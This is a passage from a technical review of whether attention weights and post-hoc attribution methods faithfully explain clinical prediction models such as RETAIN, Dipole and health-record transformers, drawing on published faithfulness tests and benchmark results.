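RETAIN did no better than logistic regression on any of the three tasks and did clearly worse on one. In the heart failure experiments ten years earlier, it had beaten logistic regression by 0.08. The amount of training data doesn't explain the reversal, since the first two asthma tasks had about 19,600 training patients and the heart failure task about 24,600. The order of visits may matter less for asthma, or RETAIN may have needed more careful tuning. Du and colleagues did not train a plain recurrent network, so their results can't show whether the loss comes from RETAIN's interpretable structure or from using a recurrent network.

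RETAIN's rank also changes with the outcome. Among the eight existing models that *RePrompT* (2026) compares on MIMIC-IV, RETAIN had the highest AUC for readmission and the lowest for death. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. RETAIN's AUC for predicting death in MIMIC-III is 0.549 in *PyHealth 2.0*, 0.608 in *RePrompT*, 0.731 in the TA-RNN experiments and 0.839 in those of Sui and colleagues. This spread of 0.29 for one model on one database is far larger than any difference between visit-level and code-level models within a single study. Sui and colleagues used measurements from the first 48 hours of intensive care, which predict a patient's immediate risk of death better than codes from earlier stays do.

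A developer can get scores for single codes without accepting RETAIN's accuracy. Du and colleagues computed such scores from the gradients of the trained transformer, which leaves its predictions unchanged.

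## Do attention weights show what the network used?

Researchers test whether attention weights are faithful by comparing them with other measures of importance, or by changing them in a trained network and checking whether the output changes. The tests suggest that weights on recurrent hidden states are a rough guide to what mattered, and that different weights often give the same prediction. Most experiments used text, so only some of the findings apply to sequences of visits.

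### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cite the RETAIN paper among those that present attention as a source of interpretability, but the network they tested is closer to Dipole. A bidirectional LSTM runs over the words of a text, attention combines its hidden states, and a linear layer makes the prediction. Two of their tasks use discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, which are about 2,000 words long. The network predicts whether a summary carries the ICD-9 code for diabetes in one task, and whether a patient's anemia is acute or chronic in the other.

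If larger attention weights mark more important words, ranking words by weight should give roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two such measures. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted and the whole network is run again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges below cover the two classes of each task.

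| Attention weights compared with | Diabetes, τ | Anemia, τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients, LSTM | 0.38–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 |
| Leave-one-out scores, LSTM | 0.38–0.44 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Gradients, network without recurrence | 0.68 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.42 means that 71% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings, while 0.81 means about 90%. The network without recurrence processes each word's embedding separately, so each of its weights applies to a vector that represents one word. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower for the LSTM because its states mix information from several words, just as Dipole's states mix information from several visits.

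Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so hundreds of irrelevant words in arbitrary order could lower the score. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was still higher than the agreement involving attention weights by more than 0.2 on average. They also say that the weights may agree better with the other measures on the few most important words.

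Another objection is that neither comparison measure is known to be right. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work that found little agreement among a range of scoring methods. That work rejected agreement as a test because such a test assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal. A low τ therefore shows that two rankings conflict, but not which is wrong.

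### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also replaced the weights while leaving the hidden states unchanged. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. Their measure of difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that don't overlap.

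The made-up patient from the first section shows how such weights can exist. The output layer gives the January, June and November states scores of −0.1, 0.55 and 1.40. Their attention-weighted average is about 1.0, and adding the constant of −2 gives a logit of −1.0. All three sets of weights below give this logit and therefore a risk of 27%.

| Weights | January | June | November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
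| Original | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Alternative without June | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Alternative without January | 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

June's weight can be almost a quarter or zero. But November's weight is always at least 0.52, because the other two states can't average 1.0 on their own. The divergence from the original weights never exceeds about 0.09. If all three states had scores near 1.0, any weights would give nearly the same prediction.

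For a similar reason, when the network detected diabetes, the search found only weights similar to the originals, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words almost settle the diagnosis, so the predicted probability falls sharply if those words lose weight. When the network found no diabetes, the summary had no such words, and very different weights gave the same answer. Jain and Wallace describe the search's failure to find very different weights as an exception. For many texts in every dataset they used, very different weights left the output almost unchanged, even when one word originally had a large weight.

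### Borrowed weights on clinical notes

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) extended the tests to outcomes closer to those that health-record models predict. The study used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had. It also predicted readmission for complications among 7,174 hip and knee surgery patients at Mass General Hospital. The correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for a network without recurrence.

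They then replaced the learned attention weights with weights from a logistic regression on word counts. A word with a large regression coefficient, positive or negative, gets a large weight regardless of the surrounding text. The table shows the AUC for each version of the LSTM.

| Task | No attention | Learned weights | Regression weights, inserted after training | Regression weights, used in training |
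| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Leaving out attention lowered predictive performance by 0.08 to 0.13. Inserting weights that never occurred in training lowered it by at most 0.05, and improved it for knee surgery. So the network needs attention to predict well, but it doesn't need the particular weights it learned.

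The regression weights favor words that predict the outcome, though, so it isn't surprising that they work. With these weights, performance also dropped more when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for death and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions.

### Removing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their data were questions classified by topic and reviews classified by rating, and included no medical texts.

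In networks that weight the sentences of a text, removing the largest weight changed the predicted class in only 9% to 14% of texts. Large weights still mattered more than others. In 1% to 3% of texts, removing a randomly chosen weight changed the class when removing the largest did not.

Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one at a time, in ranked order, until the model's predicted class changed. They ranked the weights either by size or by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to each weight and so takes into account the content of the state it multiplies. They tested 16 models in which a recurrent or convolutional layer mixes neighboring words before the attention step. In ten of them, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the size ranking for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.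 In models without a mixing layer, ranking by size did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

A removed state may have been relevant even if the predicted class stays the same. As Serrano and Smith point out, several sentences may each be enough to identify a question's topic. Likewise, if a doctor records heart failure at every visit, removing one visit's weight may barely change the prediction even though the diagnosis determines it.

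Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, applied this method to intensive-care measurements. Their model, which has no recurrent network, forecasts a patient's next test results and vital signs by weighting the latest reading and recent trend of each variable. Removing the three largest weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, while removing the three smallest changed it by only about 0.00001. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

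Joshi and Hauskrecht's comparison is much easier to pass than Serrano and Smith's. Removing three weights close to zero barely changes a weighted sum, regardless of how the model uses those variables. Joshi and Hauskrecht did not test whether ranking variables by gradient would have found more influential ones. CVTA also adds a variable's last reading to the forecast outside the attention step. In one example, it forecast a lactate level of 21.33, of which 16.96 was the last reading, so the weights could explain only the predicted rise of 4.37.

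### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the comparison with gradients convincing but reject the conclusions that Jain and Wallace drew from replacing weights. They argue that the attention component normally learns together with the other layers, so weights inserted by hand don't come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace also searched for replacement weights separately for each text, which gave them far more freedom than a single network has. A yes-or-no prediction depends on one weighted average, and many different weightings of 179 words, the mean length of a film review in their data, give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one.

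They therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On diabetes, one such network kept the original F1 score of 0.775 with an average divergence of 0.41. On anemia, another scored 0.942, against 0.938 for the original, with a divergence of 0.48. Pushing the divergence to 0.65 on diabetes lowered the F1 score to 0.690. Networks with different weights can therefore predict equally well, but their weights can't differ as freely as the search for each text suggested.

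Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights are useful to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They gave this network fixed attention weights from several sources and trained its other layers.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes, F1 | Anemia, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 |
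| Network trained to use different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the diagnosis. But this doesn't necessarily show which words the LSTM used, since a list of medically relevant words from a textbook might help the simple network too.

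The last row supports attention less strongly than it appears to. For diabetes, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from the network whose F1 score had already fallen to 0.690. They did not report this test for the network that kept its accuracy at a divergence of 0.41. For anemia, weights that diverged from the originals by an average of 0.58 were just as useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the large share of patients with chronic anemia in the data.

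In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTM with equal attention weights, which lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia. On news articles the score fell by only 0.004, so they dropped that task, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same concern applies to Dipole, which predicts almost as well without attention.

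Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on the kind of explanation a user wants. Alternative weights don't rule out a plausible explanation, but they should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction. A doctor who reads a chart of attention weights as "the model flagged this patient because of the November visit" wants a faithful account.

### Tying each state to its own input

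Tutek and Šnajder tried to make the weights more faithful by changing how the network is trained. Besides penalizing the distance between a word's state and its embedding, they tried appending the embedding to the state. They also trained the network to guess hidden words from their context, which encourages its states to keep information about individual words. They then replaced the weights in each trained network. The table shows the results on anemia, with F1 scores in percent.

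| Training | F1 with learned weights | Change with equal weights | Change with shuffled weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 92.4 | −21.6 | −22.4 |
| Embedding appended to the state | 92.8 | −19.3 | −22.2 |
| Distance penalty | 91.3 | −31.4 | −27.6 |
| Guessing hidden words | 89.7 | −35.0 | −37.7 |

Tutek and Šnajder regard a larger fall as an improvement because it means that fewer alternative weights can produce the same predictions. The penalty and the guessing task produced a larger fall but lowered F1 by one to three points. Appending the embedding did not produce a larger fall, perhaps because the network can make its predictions without using the added numbers. However, a larger fall shows only that the output depends on the weights, not that the words with the largest weights were necessary for the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder also say that the method isn't foolproof.

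Even the ordinary network lost 22 points, so its weights mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter's network lost only 4 points on the same task because they retrained it, which let the other layers adapt to equal weights. The difference was larger on diabetes, where a retrained network reached an F1 score of 0.706, but every replacement that Tutek and Šnajder tried reduced the score to zero, meaning that the network no longer correctly identified any patients with diabetes.

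*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* also describes a way to keep states apart without a penalty. The network subtracts from each new state the part that points in the same direction as the average of the earlier states. This could be a problem for health records, because if a patient has the same chronic diagnosis at every visit, the later states might lose the information that the visits share.

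### Different training runs, different weights

A random seed sets the random numbers from which training starts. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained the same networks with ten different seeds on most of Jain and Wallace's tasks. On average, 40% to 60% of the words an explanation ranked as most important differed from one seed to another. The attention weights for the diabetes task were among the least stable, although the accuracy of the LSTMs had a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who used eight seeds, also found that the weights varied widely on summaries without diabetes.

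This doesn't prove that the weights are unfaithful. The two networks may have learned to use different words, and each chart may accurately show what its own network used. Madhyastha and Jain found similar instability in gradient scores and in LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behavior around one input, which suggests that the networks themselves differ. Still, a doctor who sees a chart from one training run can't assume that an equally accurate model would produce the same explanation.

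Madhyastha and Jain made the networks more stable by repeatedly replacing their parameters with a running average over training. In one comparison, this reduced the differences between attention weights by about 60%. Their convolutional network's accuracy on diabetes fell from 87.4% to 85.9%, while the LSTM's did not change.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, found that small changes to the input can also alter the weights, as when they replaced "film" with "movie" and "horrible" with "terrible" in a short review. The prediction went from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive. They propose substitute weights that resist such changes and give nearly the same predictions. The substitutes are also designed to keep many of the original top-ranked words, even if the original weights highlighted the wrong ones.

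### From notes to visits

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats these tests on coded visits, though one may exist. *RASPER*, published in 2026, still uses the older interpretation, describing RETAIN's visit weights as capturing the "relative importance" of visits.

The criticism of mixed hidden states applies directly to Dipole, but the effects may be smaller. Equal weights give each word of a 2,000-word summary a weight of 0.0005, so a decisive word contributes almost nothing, while each of five visits would still get 0.2. On film-review sentences of about 17 words, equal weights lowered the F1 score of Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary network by only 2.8 points. Changing Dipole's weights might therefore have little effect on its predictions, especially since the latest state bypasses them.

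Dipole ranks hundreds of categories at once, so alternative weights would have to preserve the whole ranking. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling attention weights had much more effect in a question-answering task with many possible answers. Ma and colleagues could test this for their published patient by trying all 24 orders of the four weights and checking whether the top categories change.

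RETAIN applies its attention weights to plain visit embeddings, so it resembles the networks without recurrence, whose weights agreed better with gradients. But Jain and colleagues found that alternative weights usually left the prediction unchanged in those networks too. RETAIN's $\alpha$ also has the identifiability problem described earlier, so a visit with a large $\alpha$ may not have been essential to the prediction.

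Jain and Wallace's gradient test would be uninformative for RETAIN's contributions. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, and RETAIN's gradient for a code that is present then equals the code's contribution $\omega_{jk}$. Ranking these codes by gradient would therefore always give the same order as ranking them by contribution. The leave-one-out test would be more informative because the model recomputes its weights. To check stability, developers could train RETAIN with several random seeds and compare the contributions.

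## Feature scores computed after training, and tests that remove features

Dipole and RETAIN produce their attention weights while making a prediction. Post-hoc attribution instead computes a score for each feature after training, without changing the model, using either the model's gradients or its outputs on altered records. This works for almost any model, so researchers can score single codes even with Dipole or a plain recurrent network, and developers don't have to build feature-level detail into the architecture. These scores can also be unfaithful, and researchers usually check them by removing the highest-scored features and running the model again.

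### Three ways to compute the scores

Integrated Gradients compares the patient's record $x$ with a baseline $x^0$, often a record of zeros. It moves from the baseline to the record in small steps and averages each feature's gradient along the way:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i^0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + a(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

The scores of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, the difference between the two outputs.

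Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. Applied to a model, they measure how much the output changes when a feature joins a subset $S$ of the other features, and average this change over all the orders in which the features could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

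$F$ is the set of all features. A record with 160 codes has about $10^{48}$ subsets, so a method called Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of the subsets.

The extreme case from the RETAIN section shows what these methods add. A dysrhythmia raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9, but RETAIN attributed everything to a routine consultation in the same visit. Excluding the constant term, the logit is 0 with neither code, 0 with the dysrhythmia alone, 0.4 with the consultation alone, and 3.6 with both.

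| Score | Consultation | Dysrhythmia | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RETAIN's contribution | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Shapley value | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, if β rises in a straight line | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Integrated Gradients, if β rises only near the end | 0.72 | 2.88 | 3.6 |

The dysrhythmia adds nothing if it is added first and 3.2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1.6. Integrated Gradients gives the same value if $\beta$ rises steadily as the dysrhythmia input goes from 0 to 1. In the last row, $\beta$ stays at 0.1 until that input reaches 0.9 and then rises steeply. For real patients the input is always 0 or 1, so the Integrated Gradients score depends partly on how the network behaves for inputs that never occur.

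All four rows have the same sum. If every code in a RETAIN model is set to zero, the logit equals the constant $b$, so Integrated Gradients with this baseline always divides the same total as the contributions $\omega$. Unlike $\omega$, Integrated Gradients also credits a code for changing the attention weights. Developers who already use RETAIN could compute both scores to see how much the contributions leave out.

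Gradient-weighted attention is a method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed for transformers in 2021. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. For a single attention layer, the idea can be written as

$$s_i = \max\left(0,\; \alpha_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_i}\right)$$

A transformer has several layers, each with several sets of weights, and the full method combines them to reach the input. For the made-up patient, the attention weights were 0.14, 0.23 and 0.63, and the gradients are the scores of the three states: −0.1, 0.55 and 1.40. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative products to zero gives the visits scores of 0, 0.13 and 0.88. January scores zero because its state lowers the logit, which can't be seen from its raw weight of 0.14. However, these scores still apply to hidden states that mix information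 from different visits.

In RETAIN, multiplying $\alpha_j$ by its gradient gives $\alpha_j W(\beta_j \odot v_j)$, which is exactly the visit's total contribution. RETAIN's contribution scores for whole visits, introduced in 2016, are therefore a signed form of gradient-weighted attention.

### Measuring the effect of removal

Two measures are common. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the highest-scored features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept:

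$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone})$$

$R$ is the set of highest-scored features. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 60%, and an explanation selects the codes for dysrhythmia and valve disease. If the predicted risk is 20% without these codes and 55% with only these codes, comprehensiveness is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

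When a test removes a measurement, the result depends on what replaces it. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) uses the patient's previous value. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) uses the patient's average over the whole period. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares deleting the measurement, replacing it with the median of the training data, and replacing it with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. Yeo, Kang and colleagues prefer the last option because it produces the most realistic records.

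If a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, stays at four times the normal level for two days, replacing one reading with the previous value, the nearest value or the patient's average changes nothing. Creatinine would then appear unimportant in the test even if the model relied on it heavily. Replacing the reading with the training median would probably show an effect. The more realistic replacements mainly test whether the model uses changes in a measurement, and may not detect its reliance on a constant level.

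Deletion is more natural for codes, since every record lacks most codes. But deleting a diabetes code while leaving insulin in place creates an unusual record, and the model's output for it may not help much in explaining the original prediction.

### The PyHealth study

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues published a comparison of post-hoc methods on health records, using the open-source toolkit PyHealth. They trained models on MIMIC-IV to predict death (137,778 patients), diabetic ketoacidosis (179,945 samples) and length of stay (220,853 samples). The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, with the time between them.

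They used three models for each task: StageNet, which is a recurrent network, StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet, and a transformer. This gives nine combinations of model and task, six of which include attention. Besides the three methods above, they tested LIME, DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers, and GIM, which adjusts gradients to suit attention in language models. They explained about 1,000 random samples, scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), and compared the methods with a random ranking of the features.

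| Method | Beat Integrated Gradients | Beat Kernel SHAP | Beat random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2 of 9 | – | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

The weak results of the last three methods are a warning, because a method can do worse than a random ranking and still produce a convincing chart. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, all on models with attention.

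The evidence that gradient-weighted attention is more faithful than Integrated Gradients is weak. If the two methods were equally good, each would have about a one-in-three chance of winning at least four of six comparisons. Fan and colleagues attribute gradient-weighted attention's poor result for the transformer on length of stay to the model's accuracy of only 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet.

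The methods differ more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, so it would probably take roughly three hours for the same job. A researcher looking for errors across a whole population would notice the difference, though a hospital that explains one patient at a time might not.

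Fan and colleagues also conclude that adding attention to a recurrent model does not harm its predictions. Their own results are more mixed.

| Task and measure | StageNet | StageAttn | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death, AUC | 0.9576 | 0.9441 | 0.9488 |
| Death, area under precision-recall curve | 0.6870 | 0.6955 | 0.6134 |
| Ketoacidosis, AUC | 0.8604 | 0.8448 | 0.8400 |
| Ketoacidosis, area under precision-recall curve | 0.0789 | 0.0783 | 0.1075 |
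| Ketoacidosis, F1 | 0.1682 | 0.0571 | 0.0938 |
| Length of stay, accuracy | 0.5862 | 0.5819 | 0.2434 |

Adding attention lowered the AUC by 0.014 for death and 0.016 for ketoacidosis, and cut the F1 score for ketoacidosis by two thirds. F1 depends on the threshold above which the model flags a patient. Because the area under the precision-recall curve barely changed, a different threshold might recover much of that loss. The table doesn't report variation across training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance. Attention may have slightly reduced accuracy, and a developer could avoid any such loss by keeping StageNet and using Integrated Gradients.

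The win counts compare methods on the same model, so they can't show whether attention makes a model easier to explain. Fan and colleagues didn't test raw attention weights or RETAIN's contributions. Their results support multiplying attention by gradients, but not reading the weights of a model like Dipole directly.

### Raw attention under the same kind of test

Yeo and colleagues did include raw attention weights. They trained models on 48 hours of intensive-care data from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death, readmission and long stays. They removed different fractions of the top-ranked measurements and summarized the resulting changes in a single number, where higher means more faithful. The table shows the averages for the four models with attention scores.

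| Model explained | Raw attention | Integrated Gradients | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer on values sorted into ranges | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Same, with pretraining | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE, part transformer | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| STraTS, a transformer on exact values | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

Raw attention beat the random ranking for every model, so it contains some information about what the models used. It roughly matched Integrated Gradients for two models and did much worse for the other two. Pretraining cut its score by almost two thirds without changing the architecture. A developer therefore can't assume that attention weights are a good guide in one model just because they were in a similar one. These models aren't recurrent, so the figures are only indirect evidence about Dipole.

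CVTA, the forecasting model from the previous section, passed a weaker test. When Joshi and Hauskrecht masked its three largest attention weights, the mean squared error rose to nearly 20 times its normal level of about 0.0023. Among individual variables, the error rose by a factor of 47 for sodium and 131 for oxygen saturation, but by only 19% for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

Part of this increase may come from how they masked the weights. After setting three weights to zero, Joshi and Hauskrecht rescaled the others to sum to one. In their published creatinine example, the three largest weights sum to 0.91, so removing them would multiply every other weight by about 11. The prediction would then depend on variables that normally have almost no weight. The larger error could come from this unfamiliar weighting as well as from the loss of the important variables. Masking three random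 weights with a similar total would have helped separate the two effects.

### RETAIN on data where the answer is known

With real patients, nobody knows which features a model should have used. Two groups therefore created data in which they knew the important inputs, and both included RETAIN in their comparisons.

Tonekaboni and colleagues did so to test their own method, FIT, which scores a new measurement by how much of the change in the prediction it explains. For a set $S$ of measurements at time $t$,

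$$I(S, t) = KL\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - KL\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

$X_{0:t}$ is everything recorded up to time $t$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 10% to 40% in an hour, which is a divergence of 0.31. If the new lactate value alone brings the prediction to 35%, the remaining divergence is about 0.01, so lactate scores about 0.31. If the new potassium value alone gives a prediction of only 12%, potassium scores 0.06. To leave out the other new values, FIT replaces them with plausible ones from a second model trained to continue the patient's record.

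In the simplest test, the correct label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of three series, and spikes in the other two don't affect it. In the "state" test, a hidden state determines which series sets the label, and the "switch-feature" test is a more complex version of this. The AUC in the first three rows is the probability that an explanation scores an important input above an unimportant one. The last row uses real intensive-care data and shows how much the AUC for predicting death fell after Tonekaboni and colleagues removed each patient's 50 top-ranked observations.

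| Test | RETAIN | Integrated Gradients | FIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spike, AUC | 0.249 | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| State, AUC | 0.510 | 0.565 | 0.798 |
| Switch-feature, AUC | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.720 |
| Death in MIMIC-III, fall in AUC | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.133 |

RETAIN did worse than chance on the spikes and about as well as chance on the other two synthetic tests. On the MIMIC-III test, it had the smallest effect of the eight methods.

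The state test is harsher than it looks because Tonekaboni and colleagues count an input as important only at the moment the hidden state changes, although the relevant series determines the label at every step. They acknowledge that attention and gradient methods can find the right series but keep highlighting it after the change, which counts as an error under this definition.

Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the state test with a different definition, under which one of the three series is important at every step. Their method, Dynamask, learns a number $m$ between 0 and 1 for every measurement and blends the measurement with the average $\mu$ of its neighbors in time:

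$$\tilde x_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \mu_{t,i}$$

For a blood pressure of 80 with a local average of 100, an $m$ of 1 leaves the value at 80 and an $m$ of 0.25 changes it to 95. Dynamask searches for the smallest set of values that it must leave unchanged to keep the prediction nearly the same.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RETAIN | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 |
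| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Precision is the share of highlighted inputs that are important, and recall is the share of important inputs that an explanation highlights, both averaged over different cutoffs. A third of the inputs are important, so random scores would have a precision of about 0.33. RETAIN's precision was only slightly higher, and FIT lost most of its earlier advantage when the definition changed.

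These results count against using RETAIN to find important measurements, but they don't prove that its contributions are unfaithful. RETAIN can only explain its own predictions, while the other methods explained a separately trained recurrent network. RETAIN may have learned the task poorly or differently, and its contributions may have accurately reflected what it learned. Both groups also used a few continuous series rather than visits with sets of codes. A fairer test would plant an informative code in patients' records, as AlSaad and colleagues did for their asthma model, and compare RETAIN's contributions with those from Integrated Gradients on the same trained RETAIN model.

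Tests run by a method's developers also tend to favor that method. Dynamask ranked first in experiments by its developers, Crabbé and van der Schaar, but Yeo and colleagues found it less faithful than Integrated Gradients for all five models they tested.

### Explaining transformers trained on coded records

Three papers from 2026 show how researchers now explain transformers for health records. All three compute their explanations after training, but the explanations differ in how closely they are tied to the original model.

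#### Integrated Gradients on codes: BERT-LER

Du and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to BERT-LER, the pretrained transformer that outperformed RETAIN in their asthma experiments. Its input is a dated sequence of up to 512 codes. Gradients need continuous inputs, so they used the embedding of each code, with a vector of zeros as the baseline. They then summed the scores across the dimensions of each embedding to get one signed number per recorded code. RETAIN's contributions have the same granularity, but Integrated Gradients does not restrict the model's architecture.

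For a laboratory test, the model adds two embeddings, one for the test and one for which of ten ranges the result falls in. The published score covers both, so it doesn't show whether the prediction depended on the result or only on the fact that a doctor ordered the test. Du and colleagues warn that doctors order some tests mainly for hospital patients, so a test can indicate where the patient was treated. They could have split the score between the two embeddings. Integrated Gradients multiplies the summed embedding by an average gradient, so each embedding's share can be calculated separately.

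A version trained without the test results had an AUC of 0.787 instead of 0.910 for anemia, so the results clearly mattered there. For loss of asthma control, the AUC was 0.676 instead of 0.682, so the presence of a test, rather than its result, may explain much of the test's score in the asthma charts.

A single drug can also appear under several codes. The asthma inhaler albuterol has many, so its total influence is split across separate entries in the ranking.

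Du and colleagues judge the explanations mainly by whether they match the medical literature and the explanations of other models. For anemia, BERT-LER's top features include high red blood cell counts, while none of RETAIN's have a clear link to the condition. This makes BERT-LER's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that RETAIN's was unfaithful, because RETAIN predicted anemia less well and may actually have relied on less relevant codes. For asthma, the two models' top features were similar.

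#### Explaining a copy: X-FEMR

In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain CLMBR, the pretrained Stanford model, by training a smaller transformer to imitate its decisions and then computing Shapley values for the copy. The two tasks are predicting hospital stays of at least seven days and transfers to intensive care.

This approach depends on how well the copy matches the original. Huang and colleagues say that it closely approximates CLMBR and note that some of its accuracy figures are higher. But the copy's figures seem to measure agreement with CLMBR, while CLMBR's own figures measure whether its predictions were right. For intensive care, the copy has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.9938, which is only possible if about 0.8% of the test patients count as positive. That is close to the 1% whom CLMBR flags and far from the 4.4% who were actually transferred.

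On this reading, the copy identified only a quarter of the patients whom CLMBR flagged for intensive care, probably one out of four in a test set of that size. For long stays, it identified 60% of the patients CLMBR flagged, but most of the patients it flagged were ones CLMBR had not flagged. We may therefore learn little about CLMBR from an explanation of the copy. Huang and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation. CLMBR's weights are public, so they could have used gradients from the original model, although they consider Integrated Gradients fragile.

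The explanations were evaluated by the share of highlighted events that appear on a list of clinically validated predictors. This share was 0.31 for long stays and 0.27 for intensive care. Most of the matches were routine measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, which are also among the most frequent events in hospital records. Without the share for randomly chosen events, it is unclear whether 0.31 is high. The share also measures how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the model.

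#### Patterns inside the model: temporal sparse autoencoders

Integrated Gradients gives a separate score to each input. Yeo and colleagues instead look for patterns that the model represents internally, such as falling blood pressure together with rising lactate. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each of the first network's internal vectors from a few patterns in a large dictionary. If this works, those few patterns give a shorter description of what the vector contains.

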